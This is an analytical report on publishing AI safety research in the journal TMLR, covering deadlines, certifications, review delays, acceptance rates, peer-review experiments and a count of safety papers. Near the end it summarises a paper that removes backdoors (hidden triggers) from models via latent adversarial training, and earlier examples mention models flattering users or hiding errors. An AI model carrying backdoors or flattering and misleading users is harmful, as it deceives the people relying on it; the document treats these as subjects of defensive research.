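In return, authors get a much later deadline. An author who missed the May 2026 NeurIPS deadline by a day and submitted to TMLR instead could have had a decision around 9 July, if the editors had met their target. That would have left eleven weeks to prepare the final version and request a place by 26 September. With a J2C Certification, the author could have presented the paper at that year's NeurIPS.

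They would have been taking a risk, though. The journal's reviews often run late, and an acceptance email isn't enough to request a place, because the final version must already be on OpenReview. The organisers also refuse all extensions.

### Two safety papers that became posters

Two 2023 papers show how long the route took before TMLR joined the joint track. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) surveys the weaknesses of a common method for training models on people's judgements. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) looks for tasks on which larger language models do worse.

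| | Survey by Casper and colleagues | *Inverse Scaling* |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint | 27 July 2023 | 15 June 2023 |
| Publication in TMLR | December 2023 | October 2023 |
| Poster at ICLR | April 2025 | April 2025 |

The survey's journal date comes from ETH Zurich's research repository, and ICLR's website lists both the survey and *Inverse Scaling* among its posters. Each paper appeared in the journal roughly four or five months after its preprint. Authors can post a preprint well before or after they submit to TMLR, so this gap doesn't measure the journal's review time.

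The wait for a poster was much longer, about 16 months for the survey and 18 for *Inverse Scaling*. By then the preprints had been online for 21 and 22 months, so the posters can't have done much to get the results out quickly, though they gave the authors a chance to discuss their work in person.

The survey also received a Survey Certification, according to one of TMLR's weekly digests. ICLR 2024 invited only papers with a Featured or Outstanding Certification, so the Survey Certification alone would not have qualified it for presentation there. The 2025 pilot could include papers without either of those two certifications.

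Neither paper is eligible for the joint track, because both came out before its window opens. A similar paper published now would probably have a shorter wait to present. If TMLR had published one in December 2025 with a J2C Certification, its authors would have had until 25 January to request a place at ICLR 2026 that spring.

### Judging significance after acceptance

A critic could say that certifications bring back the judgement of significance that TMLR keeps out of its acceptance criteria. The editors use the words "significant" and "novel" to define a Featured paper but avoid them in those criteria. TMLR tells reviewers that certifications are where "we make room for more speculative/editorial judgement" about significance and potential impact.

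TMLR tells action editors to recommend certifications only for papers they accept, so the decision about certification can't block a paper. A paper without a certification is still a formal publication, and its authors don't have to submit it elsewhere.

In practice, the two judgements aren't fully separate. Reviewers recommend certifications, and say whether the paper suits the joint track, when they recommend accepting or rejecting it. A reviewer who has just decided that a paper doesn't belong at NeurIPS may become less willing to accept it at all. The separate questions on the form should make this less likely. Reviews are also public, so if a reviewer openly argues for rejection on grounds of significance, the authors can reply that significance isn't one of the criteria.

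Certifications could also matter more as people get used to them. If hiring committees start to treat a TMLR paper without a J2C Certification as second-rate, judgements of significance will again affect careers, even though they no longer decide what gets published. This would hurt doctoral students most, since they have few other papers to show. They would still be better off than if they had been repeatedly rejected, because they would have a publication.

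Specialised safety work is likely to fare differently at the two steps. A careful study of one model's refusals can meet the interest criterion if a few people who study refusals would learn from it. For a J2C Certification, its reviewers and action editor must also consider it suitable for a large general conference, and they may share the mainstream preferences that the Alignment Journal's organisers complain about. Researchers who want to present their work to the wider field therefore can't count on TMLR, and might do better to submit to a conference directly or present an early version at a non-archival workshop. Those who mainly need a peer-reviewed publication can ignore this problem.

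## What the operating records show about speed and acceptance

TMLR's editors publish an annual report on the journal's size, speed and acceptance rate. Outsiders can check some of it against OpenReview's public records. TMLR's home page lists a report for 2025, with a release date of 24 January 2025 that must be a typo for 2026. The editors' figures below come from the previous report, which covers 2024 up to mid-December. These figures predate the author quotas and the clearer-writing requirement of 2026, and probably most of the recent surge in submissions.

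### More papers, slightly fewer reviewers

Cho and colleagues give these figures for 2023 and 2024:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions a month | about 100 | about 150 |
| Papers published | 550 | 908 |
| Reviewers | 2,098 | 2,026 |
| Action editors | 202 | 418 |
| Acceptance rate, all submissions | 50% | 51% |
| Acceptance rate without withdrawn and desk-rejected papers | 66% | 69% |
| Median days to decision, papers of up to 12 pages | 91 | 97 |

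The figures for 2024 are reasonably consistent. At 150 submissions a month, the journal would receive 1,800 a year, and 51% of those is 918 papers.

In 2022, the founders had planned for exactly that rate of submissions. The number of reviewers fell slightly, even though the editors invited the first author of every paper the journal had published. If every submission had received three reviews, the average reviewer would have written about 1.7 reviews in 2023 and 2.7 in 2024. Both figures are well below the default limit of six a year, so the journal should have had plenty of reviewers, but action editors often complained that they couldn't find responsive ones.

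The journal kept growing in 2025. ML Anthology's *TMLR 2025*, a page in an online bibliography, lists 1,432 papers for that year, 58% more than the editors counted for 2024. The comparison is rough because the two sources seem to assign papers to years differently. The bibliography's *TMLR 2022* page lists 216 papers, while the editors' totals imply about 280 for that year. A difference of that size is too small to explain an increase of more than 500 papers.

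The mid-2026 rate of 500 submissions every 19 days comes to about 9,600 a year. The reviewers of 2024 could have handled about 4,050 if each had written six reviews. Desk rejections and quotas will have removed some of the excess, and the reviewer pool may have grown, but the waiting times of 2024 may not apply to papers submitted now.

### How TMLR's speed compares with other venues

In 2024, half of all short papers waited more than 97 days for a decision, about five weeks longer than the editors' nine-week target. Cho and colleagues estimate that a decision would take 60 to 70 days if everyone met their deadlines.

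The median for long submissions was 113 days, 16 more than for shorter ones. Reviewers get two extra weeks for long submissions, which accounts for most of the difference, so the typical long paper doesn't seem to have been delayed much beyond that. But "long" covers everything over 12 pages, so we can't infer much from this median about papers of 60 pages.

The editors compare TMLR's median of 97 days with 126 for NeurIPS 2024 and more than 200 for JMLR. They acknowledge that the JMLR comparison is uneven. The JMLR figure dates from 2021 and ends with the first decision, which authors receive together with their reviews, so it includes no discussion between authors and reviewers. JMLR papers also tend to be much longer. The JMLR figure covers only papers sent to reviewers, while Cho and colleagues don't say whether TMLR's median includes desk rejections. If it does, TMLR looks faster than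 it is for papers that get reviewed.

NeurIPS is a closer match, but ICLR's latest schedule allows only 82 days between the full-paper deadline and the decisions. An author who finishes a paper just before that deadline would get a decision sooner than from TMLR at its 2024 pace, and would know the decision date in advance.

TMLR's main advantage is that authors rarely have to wait to submit. The full-paper deadlines of ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR in 2026, followed by the provisional ICML date in January 2027, leave gaps of 98, 142 and 119 days. A paper that is ready on a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, and waits on average for half of the gap it falls in. The average wait is therefore

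(98² + 142² + 119²) / (2 × 359) ≈ 61 days

where 359 is the sum of the gaps. Review then takes about 104 days on average, since these conferences allow 141 days (NeurIPS), 82 (ICLR) and 101 (ICML). Altogether, the author would hear about 166 days after finishing the paper.

TMLR's winter closures change this comparison very little. It stopped taking submissions for about five weeks in each of the last two winters. Averaged over all the days a paper might be ready, this adds less than two days to the wait. The closures matter much more to someone who finishes a paper in early December.

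The calculation overstates TMLR's advantage because authors don't finish papers on random days. Many plan their work around a conference deadline and have little wait before submitting. Rolling review helps most when a project runs late or when its authors never planned for a conference.

### An outside audit of decision times

In *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, Zachary Robertson of Stanford University measured the time between a paper's third review and its decision. He used a script to collect both dates from OpenReview, kept the 4,865 papers that had at least three reviews and a decision, and compared each paper's wait with TMLR's five-week limit.

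The median paper took 45.2 days, and 82.5% of papers took longer than five weeks. A quarter took more than 57 days, and one in ten took more than 72. The median was 41.5 days in 2022 and has stayed at about 45 or 46 since 2023, which suggests that the delay is a normal part of the process rather than temporary.

A decision can be late without anyone breaking a rule, because TMLR lets action editors take longer while authors and reviewers are still discussing the paper. OpenReview doesn't show when reviewers submit their recommendations, so Robertson couldn't tell how much of the delay came from reviewers and how much from action editors.

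The audit's text dates the data to 6 February 2025, but the post ends with the date 6 February 2026, which is almost certainly right. Paper number 5199 in *TMLR Submissions*, OpenReview's public list, is dated 25 June 2025, so the journal can't have reached the audit's total of more than 5,700 submissions by that February. The audit also gives this total as 5,844 in one place and 5,784 in another. The larger number fits better with its statement that about 400 papers lacked three reviews, since 5,440 papers had them. Neither discrepancy affects the median, which depends only on the 4,865 decided papers.

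A more substantial problem is that 571 papers had three reviews but no decision. Robertson treats them as unusually slow and concludes that the true median is probably somewhat higher, though authors may have withdrawn some of them after seeing the reviews. Even if all 571 fell above the median, it would rise only to about 48 days.

Together, the audit and the annual report give a rough idea of where papers get delayed. If a short paper takes 97 days and 45 of them come after the third review, about 52 come before it. TMLR's deadlines allow 28 days for that first part, so the typical paper would be about 24 days late when its third review arrives and lose only another ten days afterwards. These numbers are approximate, because medians don't subtract exactly and the audit mixes long and short papers from several years, but they fit the action editors' complaints about reviewers. Most of the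 delay seems to happen before an author has any reviews to answer, so even one who answers promptly can wait a long time.

### Do slow decisions mean rejection?

Robertson grouped the papers by how long they waited after the third review and found little difference in how often TMLR rejected them. This may reassure authors who have waited three months and fear rejection.

| Days from third review to decision | Papers | Rejected |
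|---|---|---|
| 15–35 | 851 | 26.9% |
| 35–55 | 2,636 | 27.9% |
| 55–75 | 957 | 28.4% |
| 75–100 | 330 | 30.5% |

The rate rises slightly with the wait. However, the slowest group is small, and the 3.6 percentage point difference between it and the fastest group could easily be due to chance. A long wait is therefore very weak evidence that a paper will be rejected.

The audit also calls the extra wait "pure process latency", meaning that it doesn't improve the paper. The table can't show that. The papers with the longest discussions may have started with the most serious problems, and their authors may have used the time to run new experiments or narrow their claims. TMLR could then reject these papers about as often as the others, even if the extra weeks had made many of them acceptable. To find out, someone would have to read the reviews and compare the versions of each paper.

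### What a 69% acceptance rate means

In 2024, TMLR accepted about 51 of every 100 submissions and rejected 23 after review. The editors' 69% acceptance rate excludes the other 26, which were withdrawn or desk rejected. The audit's rejection rate of roughly 28% implies a similar acceptance rate, about 72%, among papers with three reviews and a decision.

TMLR's acceptance rate is comparable with a conference's only if both are calculated the same way. ICLR (2026) reports that it accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions, or 27.4%. Excluding withdrawn and desk-rejected papers, its rate was about 39%. TMLR's 2024 rates were nearly twice as high on both measures. NeurIPS is at least as selective as ICLR and accepted 24.5% of valid submissions to its main track, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

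TMLR clearly has a lower bar for importance, as its founders intended, but its acceptance rate doesn't measure how carefully reviewers check the evidence.

Suppose a journal and a conference each receive the same 100 papers. Sixty of them support their claims, and 25 of those 60 are also important. The journal accepts every well-supported paper, so it would take 60. The conference also requires importance, so it would take 25, even though it applies the same standard of evidence. A careless journal that picked 60 of the 100 papers at random would also have an acceptance rate of 60%, but about 24 of its papers would make unsupported claims.

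Authors can also improve a paper during review by adding evidence or claiming less, so a paper that deserved rejection when it arrived may deserve acceptance two months later and count towards the high acceptance rate. And they have a reason not to submit hopeless papers, since a paper rejected after review stays online.

Conference acceptance rates look low partly because authors resubmit rejected papers. If each conference accepted a quarter of its submissions at random, and authors sent every rejected paper to the next one, 58% of papers would be accepted within three attempts, even though each conference's acceptance rate would still be 25%. Real decisions aren't random, and TMLR receives resubmissions too, but the acceptance rate from a single round of reviewing understates the share of papers that are eventually accepted.

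None of this shows that TMLR's standards are high. Its acceptance rate may also have changed since 2024, partly because of the new requirement for clear writing. In *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026) thinks many papers written by language models are too unclear to pass such a test. If the recent surge includes many such papers, TMLR probably now accepts a smaller share of all submissions, though the rate for papers that get a full review could have stayed the same.

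### A calendar for a paper about a current model

Delays matter most for evaluations, because new models can quickly make them outdated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model changes about every seven weeks.

Imagine a team that starts testing a model on 2 March 2026, the day it takes the lead. The researchers spend eight weeks on the experiments and the writing. On 27 April they post a preprint and submit the paper to TMLR. If a new model takes the lead exactly every seven weeks, this is how far behind the paper would be at each stage:

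| Event | Date | New leaders since testing began |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint and submission to TMLR | 27 April | 1 |
| TMLR decision at the nine-week target | 29 June | 2 |
| TMLR decision at the 2024 median for short papers | 2 August | 3 |
| TMLR decision at the 2024 median for long papers | 18 August | 3 |
| NeurIPS decision, if they submit there instead | 24 September | 4 |

TMLR would probably decide before NeurIPS, but neither could decide while the tested model was still the leading model. Even the preprint would come a week too late. A team that wants to warn people about the current leading model therefore has to publish its findings online, and use peer review to establish a more durable result.

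The team can make such a result easier to defend by naming the exact model version it tested and dating the experiments. The claim "the best models hide their errors" may become false when a better model appears, so it is safer to write "this model hid its errors in 12% of our tests in March." Testing several generations of models would help more, because it would show whether the problem is getting better or worse.

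Rolling review also gives the team a chance to catch up. If the third review arrives about 52 days after submission, the discussion starts around 18 June. The team could spend the next two weeks testing the model that took the lead on 8 June and add the results in a revision. If the decision came on 2 August, the newest model in the paper would then be one step behind the leader instead of three. This only works if the tests are cheap to repeat and the team still has the computing power to run them.

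The December closure can delay such plans. A team with a paper ready on 3 December 2025 couldn't submit it until 6 January, so at the median pace it would have heard back on 13 April instead of 10 March. The three large conferences offered no quicker alternative, since none had a deadline before late January. The team could still have posted its preprint in December.

### What the records leave out about safety papers

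These waiting times and acceptance rates cover machine learning papers in general. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Robertson breaks them down by subject, so their figures don't show whether TMLR handles safety papers faster or slower than others, or accepts a larger share of them.

Some difference is plausible because safety papers on narrow subjects may need reviewers who are hard to find, and late reviews already seem to cause most of the delay. But TMLR has more action editors with relevant interests than the few named earlier, including Muhao Chen of the University of California, Davis, and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University, who list AI safety, and Amrit Singh Bedi of the University of Central Florida, who lists alignment. These editors may know suitable reviewers, but those reviewers may not have time.

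Desk rejection could also affect safety papers differently. Reiter describes editors who look at a paper for 10 to 15 minutes and reject it if they think its content makes acceptance very unlikely. He warns that editors are more likely to desk-reject unusual or interdisciplinary papers than incremental ones. He is writing about desk rejection in general and gives no figures for TMLR, but his warning would apply to a safety paper that combines machine learning with philosophy or security.

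A researcher with a list of safety papers could repeat Robertson's analysis on them and compare the results with the rest of the journal. His script is about 60 lines long and needs no special access to OpenReview. The comparison would cover only papers that reached review, because TMLR keeps desk-rejected papers private. Only the journal's editors could find out whether they desk-reject safety papers more often than others.

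## What experiments on peer review suggest about judging correctness alone

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of TMLR's criteria. Such a test would randomly assign submissions either to reviewers who judge only support for the claims and interest to readers or to reviewers who also judge significance, then compare the decisions. Such trials are hard to arrange. *The present and future of peer review*, a review of proposed reforms, notes that journals must agree to randomise their submissions, and that people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. The closest evidence comes from NeurIPS, where reviewers do judge significance, and from journals in medicine and psychology.

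### Two committees judge the same papers

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, and both times authors replied to each set of reviews separately. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale and reported the results in Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

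| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither, including withdrawals | 101 | 580 |
| Share with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for the 2014 figure at 38% to 62%. The larger 2021 experiment produced almost the same figure, although some authors skewed it slightly by putting more effort into the copy of their paper that had better scores.

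ICLR seems similar. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores for 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees, and estimated that they would disagree on 20–25% of papers. This is an exploratory analysis by an independent researcher, and its method probably underestimates disagreement. When Huang checked it against NeurIPS 2021, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6% after excluding withdrawn papers.

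### How much of the disagreement concerns significance

If reviewers mostly disagree about importance, TMLR should make more consistent decisions by leaving importance out. Some evidence for this comes from NeurIPS 2014, where reviewers gave each paper a quality score from 1 to 10 and separately said whether it could have a major impact. When two committees reviewed the same papers, their average quality scores had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation for impact was only 0.27.

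This comparison somewhat disadvantages the impact scores, because reviewers had only two options for impact, and such a coarse scale tends to lower the correlation. The quality score also mixed soundness with clarity, originality and significance, so nobody knows how well the committees would have agreed on soundness alone. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers weighted these qualities differently, and recommend scoring them separately. TMLR does something similar by asking about support and interest separately.

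The 2021 experiment shows more directly what the committees disagreed about. Afterwards, the organisers showed the other committee's reviews to the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions. In 48% of the responses, the area chair called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In other cases, the committees did disagree about a paper's value or how serious its limitations were. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work.

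Fatal errors explain few of the disagreements between the committees. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless they found a flaw in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. They rejected only four of the 203 disputed papers for such a flaw. Most of the rest presumably divided the committees over importance or over weaknesses that the authors could have fixed, and TMLR gives authors time to fix such weaknesses. TMLR's decisions are therefore plausibly more consistent than those of NeurIPS, but the area chairs' answers cover fewer than half of the disputed papers.

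TMLR's acceptances would look more stable even if its reviewers agreed no better than those at NeurIPS. In 2021, the NeurIPS committees disagreed about 35% less often than random committees would have. In 2024, TMLR accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision after review. At that rate, random decisions would conflict on 2 × 0.69 × 0.31 ≈ 43% of papers, so TMLR's would conflict on about 28% if it achieved the same improvement over chance as NeurIPS. A second set of reviewers would reject only 20% of the papers that the first set accepted, but would accept 45% of those it rejected.

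A high acceptance rate therefore protects good papers from bad luck without making the reviewers more reliable. It also means that a rejection could be weak evidence about a paper, so an author whose work TMLR rejects would have good reason to revise it and try again.

Certifications may be much more arbitrary than acceptance. In 2021, one NeurIPS committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or spotlight and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. TMLR defines its Featured Certification by comparison with these honours, so a sound paper that doesn't receive the certification might have received it from a different action editor.

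Reviewers are also poor at predicting influence. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant relationship between the quality scores of papers accepted in 2014 and their citations seven years later. They found a weak relationship among rejected papers, and concluded that reviewers had been better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. This suits a journal that screens out unsupported claims first and leaves most judgements of importance to readers. Still, Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing subjective judgement altogether, because consistency can be worthless, as it would be if two committees agreed perfectly by accepting papers according to their number of references.

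A researcher could test whether support really is easier to agree on by comparing how often TMLR's reviewers agree on each of the two acceptance questions. The reviews are public, and reviewers answer both questions before they can see one another's reviews. The comparison would require no new reviewing, but it would have to allow for one question getting far more yes answers than the other.

### Whether reviewers can judge correctness

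Leaving significance out of the review criteria helps only if reviewers can tell whether the evidence supports the claims. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a draft survey of 52 published studies, describes a test of this skill. The editors of an emergency medicine journal wrote a fake report of a migraine drug trial, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and received 203 reviews. On average, the reviewers failed to mention 68% of the major errors.

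Boudreau thinks the reviewers did better than this suggests. Reviewers may notice errors they don't list, and they have little reason to keep looking after finding a few fatal ones. Only 15 of the 203 recommended accepting the paper.

That defence is weaker at TMLR, where authors can revise a paper during review and reviewers may then accept it. Suppose a paper has ten errors and its reviewers mention four. A conference would probably reject it, so the other six would do no harm for the moment. At TMLR, the authors might fix the four, satisfy the reviewers and publish the paper with six errors. A complete review is therefore more valuable when authors can revise.

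The choice of reviewers may matter more than their instructions. In a trial at a Spanish medical journal, which Boudreau also describes, 115 papers went through ordinary review, review with a reporting checklist, review with an added statistician, or review with both. The editors measured how much each paper improved on a 36-item quality scale. Papers gained 4.5 points under ordinary review, 4.7 with the checklist, and 9.1 with a statistician. Part of the larger gain may have come from having an extra reviewer. Still, an action editor handling a safety paper that depends on unusual statistics should probably look for a reviewer who knows those statistics rather than rely on TMLR's review form to reveal problems.

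### The same study with a positive or a null result

Reviewers may also apply different standards to different results. To test this, Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent two versions of a fabricated medical trial to reviewers at two orthopaedics journals. One version reported a positive finding, and the other reported no difference between the treatments. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, 210 reviewers responded.

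Reviewers recommended the positive version more often. At one of the journals, 98% of reviewers who read the positive version favoured publication, compared with 71% for the null version, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. Reviewers also found more errors in the null version and rated the positive version's methods higher, although the methods were the same.

The difference in methods scores is the most worrying result for TMLR, because a reviewer who dislikes null results may sincerely believe the study was badly done, without calling the results unimportant.

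The experiment used a single fake paper in one medical specialty. The journals had also warned reviewers that a test manuscript might arrive during the year, but did not identify it. The warning might have made reviewers more careful than usual, so the bias could be larger in ordinary reviewing.

Mahoney found much the same pattern in a 1977 experiment. He sent behavioural scientists versions of one paper with identical introductions and methods but different results. Boudreau reports that reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results supported the paper's hypothesis. Mahoney had also planted a contradiction, which about 71% of reviewers noticed when the results were negative, compared with 31% when they were positive. The numbers are shaky because the 67 reviews were spread over five versions. Boudreau adds that the hypothesis was controversial, so some reviewers may have preferred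 to see it fail.

In both experiments, reviewers checked the positive papers less thoroughly. A journal with this bias would lose good null results and also publish positive claims that its reviewers would have questioned if the same study's results had not been positive.

Other studies found a smaller bias or none. In a field experiment that Discover Magazine covered, 127 conference reviewers scored an abstract about one point higher out of ten when its result was statistically significant. The researchers thought this was unlikely to affect acceptance much. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) looked at real submissions to *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, one of the two journals in Emerson's experiment, and found that the journal accepted positive and non-positive studies at similar rates.

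These findings and Emerson's could both be true. Editors may overrule biased reviewers. Authors may also submit null results only from unusually strong studies, in which case equal acceptance rates would hide a higher standard for null results. Okike and colleagues instead attribute the shortage of null results in orthopaedics largely to researchers who don't submit them.

None of these experiments involved machine learning or reviewers who had been told to ignore significance. They give reason to suspect a bias at TMLR, but they can't show how large it is or how much the journal's instructions reduce it.

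### How the preference can survive TMLR's rules

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* replicates a 1988 experiment on this bias, in which people judged medical decisions. Reviewers may show a similar bias when they see a disappointing result and start looking for what the researchers did wrong.

Imagine two teams that each try to stop a language model from flattering its users. Each tests the ordinary model on 200 prompts and the modified model on another 200. Flattery falls from 40% of answers to 25% in the first team's paper, and from 40% to 38% in the second's. A reviewer recommends accepting the first paper, while a reviewer of the second asks whether the code had a bug, whether the team tuned its method properly and whether 200 prompts were enough.

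Some of this extra scrutiny is justified. The 95% confidence interval for the second team's result runs from a rise of about 8 percentage points to a fall of about 12. If the team claims that its method doesn't work, the reviewer should object, because the method could still have a useful effect. The team can answer by running more prompts or by claiming only that a fall of more than 12 points is unlikely.

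The questions about bugs and tuning are harder to justify if only one team has to answer them. A bug could also have produced the first team's success, for example by cutting off the modified model's answers before any flattery appeared. The reviewer of the first paper had no disappointing result to explain and didn't look for a bug.

TMLR's interest criterion protects the second team from a reviewer who says that nobody cares about failures. It doesn't help if the reviewer answers no to the support question and lists six further experiments. Each request may sound reasonable, so an action editor would struggle to see the bias in a single review. The editor can ask whether the reviewer would have wanted the same experiment if the result had been positive.

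### Accepting papers before the results exist

Registered reports prevent a study's results from influencing whether a journal accepts it. Researchers submit their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, and reviewers assess the plan. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers do what they proposed.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

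They consider it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But researchers chose which format to use, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the kinds of studies. For instance, someone who doubts a famous finding has a good reason to get a replication accepted before running it.

TMLR should get little of this benefit, because its reviewers see the results and its authors know them when deciding what to submit. Suppose researchers complete 100 studies, half of them with positive results, and write up all 50 positive ones but only 5 of the others. Even if the journal accepted every paper, 91% of those it published would be positive. A neutral acceptance rule can't correct for studies that nobody submits, although it may lead some authors to write them up.

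A journal can also hide the results of a finished study during initial review. Button, Bal and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, announced a pilot at *BMC Psychology* in which editors and reviewers first assessed the rationale and methods without seeing the findings. This would directly address the bias in Emerson's experiment, but it would be hard to apply to much machine learning research, because the preprint is often already online with the main result in its abstract, and exploratory interpretability work may have no fixed plan to assess. It would be easier to apply to an evaluation with a fixed set of tests.

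### Does publishing reviews improve them?

TMLR publishes its reviews without the reviewers' names. Reviewers might take more care when anyone can read their work, and an author with a null result can at least publicly point to unfair demands. The experiments offer only limited support for this, partly because many of them tested signed reviews instead.

The best-documented trial took place at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in 1998. According to Boudreau, the editors planted eight errors in a paper and randomly assigned reviewers to sign their reports or remain anonymous, and to see or not see the authors' names. About 221 reviewers responded. Each group found around two errors on average, and signing made no detectable difference, but with only a few dozen reviewers in each group, the trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Signing may still change the tone of reviews. *The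 academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open science, describes a separate randomised trial in which signed reviews tended to be more courteous.

*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied a policy closer to TMLR's. It examined 18,525 reviews at five Elsevier journals before and during a pilot in which the journals published their review reports. Publishing the reports did not significantly reduce people's willingness to review, which is reassuring for a journal that depends on volunteers. However, the journals did not randomise the policy, so other changes over the same period may have affected the result.

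For machine learning, the evidence comes from *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025). It used AI to assess 4,244 reviews from ICLR 2023, which published reviews of every paper, and NeurIPS 2022, which by default published them only for accepted papers. The ICLR reviews scored about 6.5% higher for correctness and 2.2% higher for completeness. Reviewers at the two conferences backed up their criticisms about equally often. The differences in score are small and could come from the conferences' different reviewers and instructions. Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, co-wrote the paper.

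The same team surveyed 2,385 people who had taken part in machine learning conferences. About half said they felt more motivated to write a good review when it might become public, but only 27% wanted venues to release all rejected manuscripts, as TMLR does for papers rejected after review. Respondents worried most that later reviewers would find the earlier rejection and hold it against the paper, and about 30% said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences. An author who expects a null result to be hard to publish may avoid TMLR for the same reason.

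## How much alignment, interpretability and evaluation work TMLR publishes

Of 151 TMLR papers in a sample from August to October 2025, 3 were clearly safety research. Under a broader definition, which includes training on human preferences and work on factual errors, the total was 10. The papers were classified one by one for this reference, based on titles and abstracts, and nobody has independently checked the counts.

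### The sample and the rules

TMLR emails its subscribers a weekly digest of newly accepted papers, with their authors and abstracts. The count covers every accepted paper in six issues, sent on 10 August (TMLR, 2025), 7 September, 21 September, 28 September, 5 October and 26 October. These issues contain about a tenth of the 1,432 papers that ML Anthology lists for 2025.

The count excludes the new submissions and new certifications that the digests also list, because TMLR may still reject a submission and many certifications go to papers from earlier weeks. *HalluEntity*, a paper on detecting facts that language models invent, was listed as accepted on 7 September and appeared again on 26 October in a long list of J2C Certifications.

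Under the strict rule, a paper counts if its abstract shows that it mainly does one of these things:

- **alignment:** tries to stop AI systems from behaving in harmful or unintended ways;
- **interpretability:** studies or directly changes a model's internal representations in order to predict or control its behaviour;
- **evaluation:** tests models for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping with cyberattacks.

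The broad rule also counts language-model papers on training from human preferences in general and on factual reliability, which covers invented facts, misplaced confidence and when a model should decline to answer. A paper on factual errors counts only under the broad rule, even if it mentions safe deployment.

Ordinary capability tests count under neither rule. *NeedleBench*, for example, is evaluation research, but it measures language models' skill at finding and combining information in very long texts.

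### The results

| Issue | Accepted papers | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 27 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 September | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| 21 September | 31 | 1 | 2 |
| 28 September | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 October | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 October | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 151 | 3 | 10 |

The strict share is 2.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 5.7%. The broad share is 6.6%, with an interval from 3.6% to 11.8%. Both intervals come from Wilson's formula:

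(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is 151 and *z* is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula works badly with so few safety papers and would put the lower limit of the strict share below zero.

If the same shares held for all of 2025, TMLR would have published about 28 safety papers that year under the strict rule and 95 under the broad one. The intervals correspond to 10 to 81 papers under the strict rule and 52 to 168 under the broad one.

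Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes a random sample and the six issues were not chosen at random. The safety share in them may also be too high, since an issue that contains a well-known safety paper is easier to come across. Safety papers also seem to cluster, as none of the 50 papers in the two October issues qualified under either rule. If the ten papers that met the broad rule were scattered at random among the 151, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of finding none in October. This pattern stood out only after the counting, so it may still be chance, but it is a good reason not to judge the journal by one or two issues.

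### What the ten papers are about

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, in TMLR's August issue, is the only alignment paper that meets the strict rule. In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to handle them properly, but the model often remains vulnerable to kinds of attack that nobody tried. Stephen Casper and three co-authors instead disturb the model's internal representations during training, so they don't need examples of the inputs that cause a failure.

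They used the method to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and to defend against types of attack left out of training. They tested it on image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with adversarial training, it usually made models both more robust to new attacks and better on ordinary inputs.

The other two papers that meet the strict rule are both surveys of interpretability research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared in TMLR's issue of 21 September, and a survey of representation engineering, which steers language models by changing their internal representations, came out a week later. The second survey fits the rule less certainly because it discusses controlling models without naming a particular danger. The sample contains no new interpretability experiment that clearly meets the rule.

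Two of the broad papers improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people prefer. Ji, He and Gu select which answers to ask people about. According to the abstract in TMLR's issue of 7 September, their method matches a standard one with roughly half as many human judgements. In the issue of 28 September, Yin and colleagues reward a model for each short, meaningful stretch of text, whereas earlier methods scored either the whole answer or every token (a word or part of one).

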